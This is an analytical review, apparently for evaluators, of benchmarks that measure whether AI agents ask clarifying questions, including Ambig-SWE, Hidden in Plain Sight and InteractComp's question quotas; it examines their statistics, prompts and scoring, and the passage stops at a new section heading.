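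The significance tests support the text. The p-values for the newer models don't match whole numbers with c = 0, so they probably come from real issue-by-issue pairs. They still set a minimum for the gap between two settings, because for a given z, b − c is smallest when c = 0, where it equals z². Sonnet 4's p-value of 9.0 × 10⁻²⁹ corresponds to a z of about 11.1, so the model must have solved at least 123 more issues in Full than in Interaction, or nearly 25 points. (An exact calculation still requires 94 issues, or 19 points.) A share of 89% allows a gap of at most 11 points. For Qwen, the minimum is 110 issues, or 22 points.

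| Model | Source of the score | Interaction | Lowest Full score consistent with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder | Text | 46% | 68% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | File-location table | about 55% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 41.8% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | File-location table | about 62% | 87% |

With the scores from the text, both models' Full scores would have to be in the high sixties, which fits two models that do about equally well on SWE-bench. With the scores from the file-location table, Sonnet 4's would have to be at least 87%, far above the 70% that its 89% share implies. An accidental swap of Sonnet 4's two p-values wouldn't reconcile these numbers either, because a rise from 62% to 70% (about 38 issues) could produce a p-value of 0.032 only if the result had changed on more than 400 of the 500 issues.

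The 89% is therefore consistent with the file-location table, and the text with the significance tests, but the two pairs conflict, so at least one of them is wrong. The tests make the text somewhat more likely to be right, because miscopying a single score is less likely to produce a wrong p-value. But this is far from conclusive, since the tests for the older models have a separate problem. Only the results for individual issues could settle the question.

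The choice determines which model ranks higher in the comparison that the extra phase was meant to fix, so neither ranking is safe to cite as a finding. If the text is right, Qwen beat Sonnet 4 by about 4 points, and Sonnet 4 recovered at most 63% of its Full performance instead of 89%. If the file-location table is right, Sonnet 4 led by about 7 points.

If the tests are sound, they also show how much each model gained from the user. Qwen, which had the extra phase, solved at least 69 more issues in Interaction than in Hidden, a gain of about 14 percentage points. Sonnet 4, which had only the standard prompt, gained at most 41 issues, or about 8 percentage points.

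## What the modified comparison can and cannot show

Vijayvargiya and colleagues added an extra phase for Qwen 3 Coder because a model that never asks questions gets no answers, so its Interaction score would only be a second measurement of how it performs without interaction. Drug trials have the same problem with patients who never take the pills, because their recovery can't show whether the drug works.

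Giving all six models the same wording would not have solved this. The standard prompt apparently got the other five to ask for the missing details, but Qwen would often have gone without them. Newer models don't always follow such instructions either. *SWE-Journey* (2026) tests coding assistants in long conversations with simulated users. Most of the models it tests ask for the user's input in fewer than 20% of their turns, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes starts implementing even when prompted to ask.

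The phase also seems to have worked. If the significance tests are sound, Qwen's gain of at least 14 points is hard to explain unless the user's answers helped. It is less clear that the phase made Qwen's interaction conditions comparable to those of the other models.

### The unmeasured effect of the extra phase

Vijayvargiya and colleagues report no Interaction score for Qwen with the standard prompt, and they ran no other model with Qwen's prompt. The size of the phase's effect is therefore unknown, but a rough calculation shows how much could depend on it. Let a be the share of issues on which Qwen would have asked a question under the standard prompt, and g its average gain from asking. If the issues on which it would have skipped asking are typical of the rest, the phase raised its score by

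(1 − a) × g.

Take g to be 14 points, the minimum from the significance test. By the scores in the paper's text, Qwen beat Claude Sonnet 4 by about 4 points. The phase accounts for that whole lead if a is below about 70%, and a larger g would raise this threshold. The researchers report only that Qwen often skipped clarification, so a could be on either side of it. (If the paper's file-location table has the right scores, Sonnet 4 led anyway and would have led by more without the phase.)

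The phase is meant to raise Qwen's score by getting it to ask, so the increase is not unfair in itself. But the phase may also have given Qwen an advantage over the other models, which could more easily start work without asking. In the separate experiment on ask rates, Sonnet 4 asked about only 82% of the summaries even when strongly encouraged to ask. If it asked equally often in Interaction, it got no information from the user on almost a fifth of the issues, and a phase like Qwen's might have increased its gain by about a fifth.

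The phase also made Qwen ask before it opened any files. That could have helped it, because early answers can keep an agent from starting in the wrong direction, or hurt it, because an agent that hasn't read the code can't ask about gaps that only the code reveals. The standard prompt also put questions first, but the two Claude Sonnet models tended to explore before asking, and the harness let them. How the answers arrive may matter as well. Gulati and colleagues suspect that facts delivered in their own message stand out more than the same facts in a task description.

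Changing how an agent asks questions has sometimes had a large measured effect, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 8-point gain in *Ask or Assume?*. The system in that study asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones, whereas Qwen's extra phase required questions on every issue, so the 8 points are only a rough indication of how large the phase's effect might be. Running Qwen with the standard prompt and Sonnet 4 with the extra phase would have measured the effect directly.

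### Other differences between runs

The four older models had 30 steps per issue. Qwen and Sonnet 4 had up to 100, along with a newer version of OpenHands and updated prompts. These differences make it hard to compare the newer models with the older ones, even apart from the extra phase.

The step limit affects what share of an agent's steps a question uses. Three exchanges with the user take up a tenth of a 30-step limit but only 3% of a 100-step one, so the older models had more reason to heed the prompt's warning about limited turns. Extra steps also help an agent that has no user, because it has time to reproduce the bug and work out the missing details. They can raise both the score without interaction and the Full score, so the gain from interaction could grow or shrink. Sonnet 4 by one account recovered a larger share of its Full score than Claude Sonnet 3.5, but this doesn't establish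 that it makes better use of answers, because the newer harness may also have contributed.

These differences don't affect comparisons among the four older models, or between Qwen and Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4's Hidden score comes from only 100 issues, which weakens its comparison with Qwen. If Sonnet 4 solved 35 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 45%. If it solved 175 out of 500, the interval would run from 31% to 39%.

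The smaller sample also raises the upper limit on Sonnet 4's gain from interaction. The earlier limit of 8 points assumed that the significance test covered all 500 issues, but a paired test can use only issues with a result in both settings, here at most 100. The gain in issues is b − c = z√(b + c), and Sonnet 4's p-value of 0.032 corresponds to a z of about 1.85. With 100 issues, the gain could be from 4 to 18 points. Qwen gained at least 14 points, so the tests don't show which of the two models gained more.

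Another limitation is that all six Interaction prompts include a warning that details are missing, which a real user who forgets to include an error message won't usually give. The warning doesn't obviously favour one model over another, but it complicates the comparison with Hidden, where the prompt has no warning. An agent that knows its instructions are incomplete may read the code more carefully and solve more issues even if the user's answers are useless, and the gain from Hidden to Interaction includes any such effect.

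### Detection and question quality

Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the extra phase does not affect two of their other results, because those results measure different capabilities. One is detection, or whether models ask questions when information is missing and refrain when it isn't. The other is the quality of their questions.

They are right about detection, which they measured in the separate experiment on ask rates, where the extra phase played no part.

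The claim is doubtful for question quality, which they measured in the Interaction setting itself. They used two measures of how much an agent learned from the user. For the first, a program turned two texts into vectors, which are lists of numbers (1,536 in this case) that represent a text's meaning. One text was the summary of the issue, and the other was the summary with the user's answers added. The researchers then calculated the cosine distance between the two vectors:

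1 − (P · Q) / (‖P‖ ‖Q‖)

Q is the vector before the conversation and P is the vector after it. Answers that only repeat the summary give a distance near 0, and new information increases it. For the second measure, GPT-4o read the summary, the questions and the answers, and rated the answers from 1 to 5. Higher ratings meant that the answers added more new and detailed information to the summary, such as which files cause the error.

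| Model | Questions per interaction | Cosine distance | GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.61 | 0.101 | 3.58 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.49 | 0.135 | about 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.80 | 0.136 | about 4 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 4.57 | 0.142 | about 4 |

Llama 3.1 did worst on both measures. Its questions were often generic, like the one about workarounds. Haiku 3.5 typically asked three questions regardless of the issue and based them on keywords in the summary. Deepseek-v2's questions were often so specific that the user might not know the answer. Sonnet 3.5's questions were about as specific but reflected a better understanding of the issue and the code.

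In this table, the cosine distance rises with the number of questions. That may be because more questions bring in more new text, whether or not it helps. Deepseek-v2 has the largest distance, but by the reconstructed counts it gained much less from the user than either Claude model. So a high score on this measure doesn't mean a model asked the questions that mattered most.

The researchers acknowledge that they treat all new information as equally important. They also tried measuring how close the agent's knowledge after the conversation came to the full issue, but the scores hardly differed between models. They argue that this measure penalises a model for asking only about what matters, because a full issue contains formatting, links and conversational fragments that an agent doesn't need. The objection is fair, but their preferred measure gives credit for new information that the agent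 doesn't need.

*Asking What Matters*, a follow-up study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, provides some evidence that the kind of information matters. They analysed 700 attempts at incomplete issues to see which kinds of information best predicted success. Error information, such as a message or a record of where the program crashed, had an average contribution of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a description of the expected behaviour. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is tentative. They also found that asking more questions often failed to improve results or made them worse, possibly because the answers added irrelevant material.

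These weaknesses apply to every model, but the extra phase also makes Qwen's results harder to interpret. Qwen asked 6.02 questions per interaction and Sonnet 4 asked 4.03. The researchers contrast Qwen's habit of asking immediately with Sonnet 4's habit of exploring the code first. But Qwen's prompt required it to ask immediately and do nothing else until the user replied, so its behaviour is not evidence that it would choose to ask before exploring.

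The phase probably also raised the number of questions. The researchers suggest that Sonnet 3.5 asked fewer questions than Deepseek-v2 because it explored the code first. If so, a model that isn't allowed to explore first should ask more. The researchers did not test this explanation, and Qwen might have asked just as many questions after reading the code. Even so, the difference between 6.02 and 4.03 isn't a reliable measure of how differently the two models ask questions.

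The information measures also do not compare the two models on equal terms, because they count what the user adds to the summary but leave out what the agent has already learned from the code. In one conversation about the `InheritDocstrings` bug, the user gave Qwen a file path, confirmed that the issue concerned Python's `@property`, and had no answer to a third question. The path counts as new information, although a search for the class name would probably have found it. An agent that ran that search first and asked about something else would get no credit for the path. The follow-up study avoids this problem because all its question-writing models ask before the coding begins.

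### Which claims the data support

The extra phase does not affect comparisons among the four older models, which shared a prompt, a harness and a step limit. Testing Qwen therefore does not weaken the evidence that the two Claude models gained more from the user than Llama 3.1 and Deepseek-v2 did.

If the significance test is sound, the comparison between Qwen's own Hidden and Interaction scores is also evidence that Qwen can benefit from interacting with a user when the prompt states that details are missing and requires it to ask about them first. The gain of at least 14 points is the combined effect of the whole setup, including the warning and the file locations that the simulated user could supply.

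Even if someone resolved the conflict between the two sets of scores, the ranking of Qwen and Sonnet 4 would not compare them under identical conditions. Qwen had to ask questions before reading the code, while Sonnet 4's prompt listed asking as the first step but left it free to explore first. Too little is known about how the mandatory asking phase affects success to correct for this difference. The ranking could still be useful to someone who plans to use each model in that way.

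The Interaction scores come closest to measuring success given that the model has asked a question. For Qwen, the score is an average over all the issues, including those where it would not have chosen to ask. A model that asks by choice may ask mainly on issues where it is stuck, and its success rate on those could be quite different.

The scores don't predict how a model will perform when asking is optional. In the detection experiment, Qwen asked nothing in its first three turns even when the prompt strongly encouraged questions. Someone who gives Qwen a vague issue and permission to ask should therefore expect a result closer to its Hidden score. If the 46% in the paper's text is correct and Qwen gained at least 14 points from interaction, its Hidden score is at most about 32%. If the 55% implied by the file-location table is correct instead, its Hidden score is at most about 41%.

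## Allowing a question versus requiring one in the prompt

Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran no model under both of their prompts, but *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two conditions in models that take an image and a text instruction. Each model attempted the same tasks twice, once when it was allowed to ask a question and once when it was told it must. The model that ranked first when questions were allowed fell to sixth of nine when they were required, while o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from seventh to second.

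The models wrote one reply to each task and had no tools, so they weren't working as agents. That makes the comparison cleaner, because only the prompt changed between the two conditions.

### 654 instructions with a hidden flaw

Each item pairs an image with an instruction that sounds ordinary but doesn't fit what the image shows. There are four kinds of flaw:

- Two facts in the image contradict each other (272 items). For example, the instruction is to find a lipstick's brand on a shopping page whose title says MAC, while the product photo says Petansy.
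- The task is impossible or unsafe (158 items), such as moving a sofa through a doorway that is too narrow.
- An object is missing (142 items), such as a frying pan that the model should pick up from an empty stove.
- The instruction fits several objects (82 items), such as "Turn off the computer and store it away" when the desk has two laptops on it.

OpenAI's o1 drafted the instructions, mostly for images from public datasets, and GPT-4o generated the pictures of impossible tasks. Human experts then reviewed 1,593 candidates and kept the 654 whose flaw was real but unstated. Some flaws are missing information that a user can supply, such as which laptop to turn off, but others, such as a doorway that is too narrow, can't be fixed by an answer.

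In the optional condition, the prompt allowed the model to ask the user a clarifying question if it needed more information to complete the task accurately. If the model was confident that it had enough information, it was supposed to answer directly, and it could not both ask and answer. In the required condition, the prompt required the model to ask a clarifying question before continuing. Neither prompt mentioned what kind of flaw to look for.

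Nobody answered the model's questions. The judge, OpenAI's text-only o1-mini, was given the instruction and the model's reply but not the image. A direct answer got credit if it pointed out the flaw, and a question got credit if it showed awareness of the flaw. The score in both conditions is therefore the share of items on which the model brought up the flaw.

### How the ranking changed

The first version of the study covered six models, and Yan and colleagues added o4-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 4 Maverick in the published version. All figures in the table are percentages. The baseline is the score when the prompt didn't mention questions.

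| Model | Baseline | Ask rate, optional | Relevant questions, optional | Score, optional | Score, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.49 | 91.13 | 87.89 | 80.25 | 66.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.36 | 56.66 | 98.10 | 60.33 | 94.47 |
| GPT-4o | 35.37 | 52.37 | 97.36 | 58.19 | 96.32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.79 | 57.18 | 93.04 | 57.03 | 92.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.47 | 58.25 | 85.03 | 53.36 | 62.90 |
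| o4-mini | 34.70 | 27.06 | 96.53 | 35.94 | 94.39 |
| o3 | 31.49 | 13.76 | 98.88 | 32.75 | 94.62 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.24 | 64.06 | 39.40 | 25.24 | 49.71 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 16.66 | 15.74 | 36.78 | 11.50 | 46.85 |

Two claims in the study's text contradict these figures. The text says LLaVA-NeXT exceeds 60% when a question is required, but the table gives 49.71%. It also says every model improves when allowed to ask, but Phi-3.5-Vision fell from 16.66% to 11.50%. The second error probably comes from using the wrong baseline, since the 4.01-point gain listed for Phi is its optional score minus InternVL's baseline.

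When asking is optional, the ranking mostly reflects how readily each model asked. Direct answers seldom mentioned the flaw (22% of the time for o3 and at most 16% for any other model), while questions were usually relevant, so models that asked more had a large advantage. For seven of the models, at least 85% of questions were relevant, and these models' scores fall into the same groups as their ask rates. InternVL asked on 91% of items and scored 80%. Four models asked on 52–58% and scored 53–60%. o4-mini asked on 27% and scored 36%, and o3 asked on 14% and scored 33%. Most of the 25-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 comes from their different ask rates.

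LLaVA-NeXT doesn't fit this pattern. It asked a question on 64% of items, but most of its questions did not identify the flaw. Another third of its replies were neither a question nor an answer in the format the prompt required, and these scored zero.

o3's score when questions were optional was a poor measure of how well it can ask them. It asked on only 90 items when it had the choice. When questions were required, it scored 94.62%, so it must have asked relevant questions on at least 93% of the items where it had chosen not to ask. The requirement also brought the four best models within two points of each other, too close to rank them with any confidence.

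The number of questions also mattered in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), which, unlike *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measures what a model learns by asking. It compares requiring a fixed number of questions, matched to the number of details removed from the request, with letting the model decide when to stop. With patient simulated users, two trained versions of a model got answers to 1.9 and 4.8 fewer questions when they could decide when to stop, which left some of the missing information unrecovered. The differences in recovery were no longer significant after adjustment for the number of questions.

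### Why InternVL did worse when it had to ask

InternVL already asked on 91% of items when questions were optional, so requiring them could raise its ask rate only slightly. Its score still fell by 13 points. If it had asked the same questions as before and added useless ones on the remaining 9% of items, it would have scored 80%. The requirement must therefore have eliminated relevant questions on more than 80 items where InternVL had asked them voluntarily. Some replies would change on any second run, but random changes should add relevant questions as well as remove them.

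Yan and colleagues don't discuss this drop. One possible explanation is that the optional prompt has the model consider whether it has enough information, which may lead it to look for what is wrong, while a generic question is enough to satisfy the required prompt. InternVL may also have answered some items directly despite the instruction. Because the scoring treats every reply in the required condition as a question, it would probably have counted those answers as irrelevant questions.

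Among other models, the share of relevant questions fell from 85% to 63% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, possibly because the requirement added questions on items where it had detected no problem. The share rose by about 10 points for both LLaVA-NeXT and Phi. Evaluators therefore can't assume that adding a mandatory step changes only the number of questions.

### What the required score leaves out

Every item in the test has a flaw, so a model never loses points for a needless question. Let p be the share of items that need a question, h the ask rate on those items and f the ask rate on the rest. The share of items on which the model makes the right choice about asking is

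p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − f).

When every item needs a question, p is 1 and f drops out. A model that always asks then gets 100%. On a test split evenly between flawed and complete items, it would get 50%, the same as a model that never asks. Requiring a question can show that o3 can raise the right problem when told to ask, but not whether it can tell a flawed task from a sound one.

An agent can also ask a relevant question and still fail the task. Yan and colleagues assume that a good question is as valuable as an answer that points out the flaw. That is reasonable when testing whether a model notices the flaw, but the user's reply may not help the model complete the task. In one typical failure in PersonaCUABench, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The run with the original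 request, in which the agent asked nothing, succeeded. Li and colleagues point out that the simulated user limits what an agent can recover by asking.

The score with a required question may be too high even as a measure of noticing. Yan and colleagues separately asked the models whether each image with contradictory facts contained a contradiction, and GPT-4o said yes for only 29% of the 272 images. To score 96.32% with a required question, it must have earned credit on at least 91% of those 272, even if it was right on all the other items. Composing a question may have made GPT-4o look more carefully, but the judge couldn't see the images and may have credited questions that touched on the right subject without identifying the contradiction.

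The judge was also less reliable when questions were required. On o3's replies, its agreement with human experts fell from 0.94 at baseline to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

Yan and colleagues' instruction to ask a clarifying question "to complete the task accurately" implies that something needs clarifying, as does Qwen 3 Coder's modified prompt in Ambig-SWE. Yan and colleagues argue that their prompts don't hint at the underlying problem, but the prompts only avoid revealing what kind of flaw an item has. Even the milder wording of the optional prompt raised InternVL from 7% to 80%.

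The models are from 2024 and 2025, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how current ones would score. Newer models still rarely ask, though. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on requests based on real ones to a commercial assistant, with information removed. None of the models asked a question on more than 11% of the requests.

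### Complete tasks as controls

The remedy for a test made up entirely of flawed items is to add complete ones. Zhang and colleagues started with 250 complete requests and made two vaguer versions of each, one that blurs what the user wants done and one that also removes details. They then gave Qwen3.5-27B a prompt that encouraged questions. Its ask rates, in percent, were:

| Qwen3.5-27B | Goal blurred | Goal blurred and details removed | Complete |
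|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Encouraging prompt | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Trained to ask | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

With the encouraging prompt, the model asked questions nearly as often on complete requests, where it had no need to, as on vague ones. Results from the vague requests alone would therefore make the prompt look much more effective than it was. By the formula above, with equal numbers of complete requests and the vaguest ones, the prompt raised the share of right choices from 50% to only 52%, while training raised it to 93%. The needless questions didn't make the answers to complete requests worse (the coverage score was 0.58 without the prompt and 0.59 with it), so they mainly took up the user's time.

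Results are similar for questions about images. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of about 8 billion parameters on 300 ambiguous and 300 clear questions, with instructions to ask for clarification only if a question was ambiguous. The models chose correctly on 55% to 63% of the questions, compared with 50% for always asking or never asking.

The researchers then steered the models more strongly towards clarification by adjusting their internal activations. Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on 92% of the ambiguous questions, up from 44%, but its share of right choices over all 600 questions fell from 63% to 51%. A test without clear questions would have shown only the improvement. When a separate classifier determined whether to steer each model towards or away from asking, the share of right choices rose to between 73% and 75%.

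Other tests cover both vague and clear tasks. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports how often a model asks a question on vague tasks and how often it answers clear ones directly. *CLEAT* (2026) combines vague and clear instructions into one accuracy figure. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents, pairs each of 48 tool-using tasks with six underspecified versions and grades all seven against the same intended result. An evaluator could run a mandatory step on both the complete task and its incomplete versions.

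The controls need checking for labelling errors. *MMPCBench* (2026) began with only flawed inputs and later added valid ones to measure false alarms. Some of the source items labelled correct contained contradictions or ambiguities, and filtering left 639 pairs. Conversely, an annotator working with Riedler and colleagues reviewed 1,928 supposedly ambiguous image questions and found that 633 were clear. Both kinds of error make a model's decisions about whether to ask look worse than they are.

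If the prompt strictly requires a question, a model that complies asks one even when the task is complete, so the rate of needless questions on complete tasks is 100% by design. Complete tasks can still measure how often the judge credits a question as relevant when nothing is wrong. For example, if a model asks "Which laptop?" about a picture with one laptop, a judge that can't see the picture may give it full marks. Evaluators could use the rate of such errors to decide how much to discount the scores on flawed tasks.

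The other measurement is whether the extra question affects task success. *How²* (2025) required an agent running Llama 3.3 70B to ask a teacher a how-to question at the start of every task. Success rose slightly, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.164), and the teacher had to step in more often. The agent already consulted its memory of earlier answers about 90% of the time, so the requirement may have added little.

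## Enforcing a minimum number of questions

A prompt that requires a question works only if the model follows it. An evaluator can instead build the requirement into the harness, which counts the agent's questions and rejects a final answer until the agent has asked a set number. Qwen 3 Coder, which often skipped the question step in its prompt, could not then finish without asking. But the harness only counts questions, so a model can meet the quota with useless ones.

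*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025; accepted by ICML in 2026) tested 17 search agents that could choose whether to ask questions, then required four of them to ask a minimum number.

### A sport that resembles baseball

Each of the 210 questions (139 in English and 71 in Chinese) describes something obscure in terms that also fit something famous. One has the answer Hornussen, a Swiss team sport. Human annotators built it in four steps:

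1. They chose a little-known target, Hornussen, and a popular look-alike, baseball.
2. They separated the facts that fit both from those that fit only the target. In both sports, the sides alternate between offence and defence, players take turns to hit, and the projectile can travel at over 100 mph. Only Hornussen has a plastic puck, defenders who block it with wooden boards, and a fan-shaped field about 300 metres long.
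3. They wrote the question from the shared facts alone.
4. They gave the distinctive facts to the user simulator.

Other annotators checked that the question and the hidden facts together allowed only one answer, and that a Google search on the question alone did not reveal it. Deng and colleagues also ran GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 with a search tool but no user, and revised any question that at least two of them answered correctly.

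The simulator, GPT-4o, receives only the hidden facts and replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know", which makes its replies easy to check. Under its prompt, the agent may not name a candidate and ask for confirmation, so it has to ask about features such as the shape of the field. On 100 exchanges, the simulator's agreement with two human annotators was 0.76 and 0.69 out of 1. That is decent but not perfect, so an agent that asks ten questions is more likely to get at least one wrong reply than one that asks two.

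### Optional asking left most models at the floor

In the main test, the agent had up to ten rounds and could search, ask or answer in each. The prompt told it to identify all missing information before answering and warned that its first understanding was probably incomplete. The table shows percentage accuracy for the eight models that Deng and colleagues also tested without a user and with all the hidden facts. The last column is the share of rounds, not tasks, in which the agent asked a question.

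| Model | Search, no user | Search, user available | All facts given | Rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.52 | 13.73 | 67.88 | 30.87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.29 | 11.74 | 65.28 | 11.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.25 | 10.28 | 69.95 | 11.09% |
| o3 | 8.81 | 10.00 | 71.50 | 15.03% |
| GPT-4o | 7.77 | 7.62 | 40.93 | 9.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.25 | 7.46 | 59.07 | 10.76% |
| GLM-4.5 | 6.74 | 7.14 | 64.77 | 0.25% |
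| Kimi K2 | 7.53 | 6.51 | 53.37 | 5.98% |

GPT-5's 13.73% was the best score of the 17 models, but it is only 7% of the way from GPT-5's floor to its ceiling. GLM-4.5 used about seven rounds per task, so 0.25% of its rounds is roughly four questions over all 210 tasks.

The low floors make this a better test of interaction than the code-repair tasks in *LHAW*, where models solved 69% to 79% without a user. An agent can seldom guess its way to Hornussen, so a much higher score is good evidence that the user's replies helped. (The floors are low partly by selection, since the annotators revised questions that models could answer alone.)

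Asking often did not guarantee a better score. GPT-4o-mini asked in 74% of its rounds and scored 7.13%, about the same as GLM-4.5. The scores also do not rank the models reliably. Rankings from repeats of the whole test had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.60, where 1 means an identical order.

Deng and colleagues then raised the round limit from 5 to 20 on a subset of 50 questions. The average number of questions asked per task rose from 1.14 to 1.90 for GPT-5, from 0.38 to 1.54 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 0.16 to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4. These increases are small for 15 extra rounds, but a higher limit should have little effect on an agent that stops early. GPT-5 had used only 4.33 of its ten rounds in the main test.

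### Results with a quota

The enforced runs also used 50 questions, with quotas from 2 to 10. The appendix doesn't label each run with its quota, but the order and the question counts fit quotas spaced two apart. In each cell below, the first number is the average questions per task and the second is accuracy in percent.

| Model | Optional, 20 rounds | Quota 2 | Quota 4 | Quota 6 | Quota 8 | Quota 10 |
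|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.9 / 20 | 4.4 / 24 | 6.1 / 20 | 8.3 / 32 | 9.4 / 40 | 11.6 / 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.5 / 10 | 5.4 / 20 | 6.7 / 22 | 9.3 / 22 | 10.8 / 16 | 12.6 / 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8 / 8 | 3.1 / 12 | 4.3 / 12 | 6.1 / 10 | 8.0 / 16 | 10.5 / 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 / 8 | 14.5 / 4 | 16.5 / 4 | 14.9 / 2 | 11.2 / 6 | 14.9 / 2 |

GPT-5's accuracy doubled, while GPT-4o-mini's fell. With 50 questions, though, each one is worth two points, and a score of 40% has a standard error of

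√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points. Small changes to the set-up also produce differences of several points. When Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 play the user in place of GPT-4o, its own score on 50 questions went from 14% to 20%.

Under the quota, GPT-5 answered 10 more of the same 50 questions correctly. In a paired test, this gain is significant at the 0.05 level unless GPT-5 got more than five of the ten questions it had previously answered correctly wrong under the quota, which is unlikely. Two quotas both gave 40% accuracy, which is also reassuring because the best of five runs is usually partly luck.

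The evidence for the other models is weaker. DeepSeek-V3.1's best enforced run has 7 more correct answers than its optional run, which is significant only if at most one answer changed from correct to incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 5, which is not quite significant even if none did (p = 0.06). Still, for both models, all five enforced runs scored higher than all three optional runs, so the quota probably helped them somewhat. GPT-4o-mini went from 4 correct answers to between 1 and 3, so the claim that the quota harmed it is based on a difference of only one to three questions.

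Deng and colleagues report the same limit of 10 rounds for the enforced runs, with one action per round, but nine of the 20 enforced runs averaged more than 10 questions, which that limit would not allow. A quota of 10 questions would also leave no round for the answer. The true limit was probably 20 rounds or more, so the table compares these runs with the 20-round optional run.

If the limit was higher than 20, the enforced runs could use more rounds than any optional run. Extra rounds alone seem to help little, since quadrupling them added only three correct answers for GPT-5 when asking was optional. But an agent that has to continue for longer may also search more, and any benefit from those searches counts as a benefit of the questions in this comparison.

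### Equal quotas did not produce equal questioning

A minimum only stops a model from asking too few questions, and models respond to it differently. Claude Sonnet 4 asked barely more than each quota required, as if the quota were a target, while the other three models usually went well past it. Under a quota of 2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.1 questions and GPT-4o-mini averaged 14.5.

An evaluator could instead compare runs with similar numbers of questions. At about six questions per task, GPT-5 scored 20%, DeepSeek-V3.1 22% and Claude Sonnet 4 10%. At nine or ten, they scored 40%, 22% and 18%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have similar scores in the first comparison but very different scores in the second, so a result at a single quota is weak evidence of which model makes better use of the user. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running several quotas and reporting the whole curve, as Deng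 and colleagues did.

### Why the same quota helped some models more

Deng and colleagues also used three measures of how useful the agents' questions were on 50 tasks: the share of questions that were useful, how far each question shifted the agent's beliefs on average, and how much more often the agent was correct after asking.

| Model | Questions | Useful | Belief change per question | Gain in correctness |
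|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 113 | 38.1% | 6.53 | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 23.3% | 3.00 | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 153 | 17.0% | 7.41 | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 269 | 21.5% | 5.02 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 35.8% | 1.60 | 2.0% |

GPT-4o-mini asked 2.4 times as many questions as GPT-5 but gained about a fifth as much. Deng and colleagues take this to mean that useful questions matter more than frequent ones. But the shares of useful questions imply that GPT-4o-mini asked about 58 of them and GPT-5 only 43, so a shortage of useful questions can't fully explain its smaller gain. GPT-4o-mini must also have done less with the replies. It may not have known the answers to begin with, since even the larger GPT-4o named only 41% of them when it had every fact.

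Claude Sonnet 4's questions were useful almost as often as GPT-5's, but the replies changed its beliefs the least of the five models. That fits its small gain under the quota, because more replies are of limited use to a model that doesn't revise its guess. The measures don't cover DeepSeek's enforced runs, which used V3.1 instead of R1. They also seem to describe questions the agents chose to ask, and questions asked to fill a quota could be worse.

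An agent can meet a minimum number of questions and still learn little, as one failed attempt at the Hornussen question shows. The agent asked whether the projectile was a ball (no), whether it was a puck (yes), whether players hit the puck with sticks (yes) and whether they played on ice ("I don't know"). It then ran three searches for puck sports, found only hockey and answered "Ice Hockey" with 75% confidence. It would have met a minimum of four questions, but its last two were about things that hockey would also explain. After the second question, it needed to test its hockey theory, for instance by asking whether defenders use boards to knock the puck out of the air.

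### How much ability was latent

Deng and colleagues conclude that models have a latent ability to interact but fail to use it because they are overconfident. The lay summary of *InteractComp* likewise attributes the low scores mainly to overconfidence rather than weak reasoning.

Their calibration figures support the point about overconfidence for GPT-5. The agents state a confidence with each answer, and the calibration error is the average gap between that confidence and their accuracy. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this calculation, GPT-5's confidence stayed between 86% and 90% in all eight runs, whether it asked one question per task or twelve. A model that is nearly 90% confident after one question is likely to answer without asking another, even when it is usually wrong.

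GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit this account. When asking was optional, it was the least confident of the four models, at roughly 41% to 56%, and asked the most questions. Under the quotas, its confidence rose to between 62% and 74% but its accuracy did not improve, so the extra replies mainly made it more confident in wrong answers.

The size of the remaining gap also limits the claim. GPT-5's score of 40% covers about half the distance from floor to ceiling, while the best scores of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cover about 28% and 21% of it. These figures are rough because the floors and ceilings come from all 210 questions. For GPT-5, then, reluctance to ask hid a good deal of ability. For the other two models, most of the shortfall remained after ten or more questions per task, so something else must account for it.

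Part of that remainder comes from the test itself. The ceiling condition gives the model every distinctive fact in one paragraph, while an agent under a quota has to propose each fact before the user can confirm it. Someone who has never heard of Hornussen is unlikely to ask whether the field is fan-shaped, so the ceiling may overstate what even an excellent questioner could reach with yes/no replies. A human user would probably mention the shape when asked what the field looks like.

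These models, too, date from 2024 and 2025, so a quota may have a quite different effect on current ones.

### Giving the decision to a separate agent

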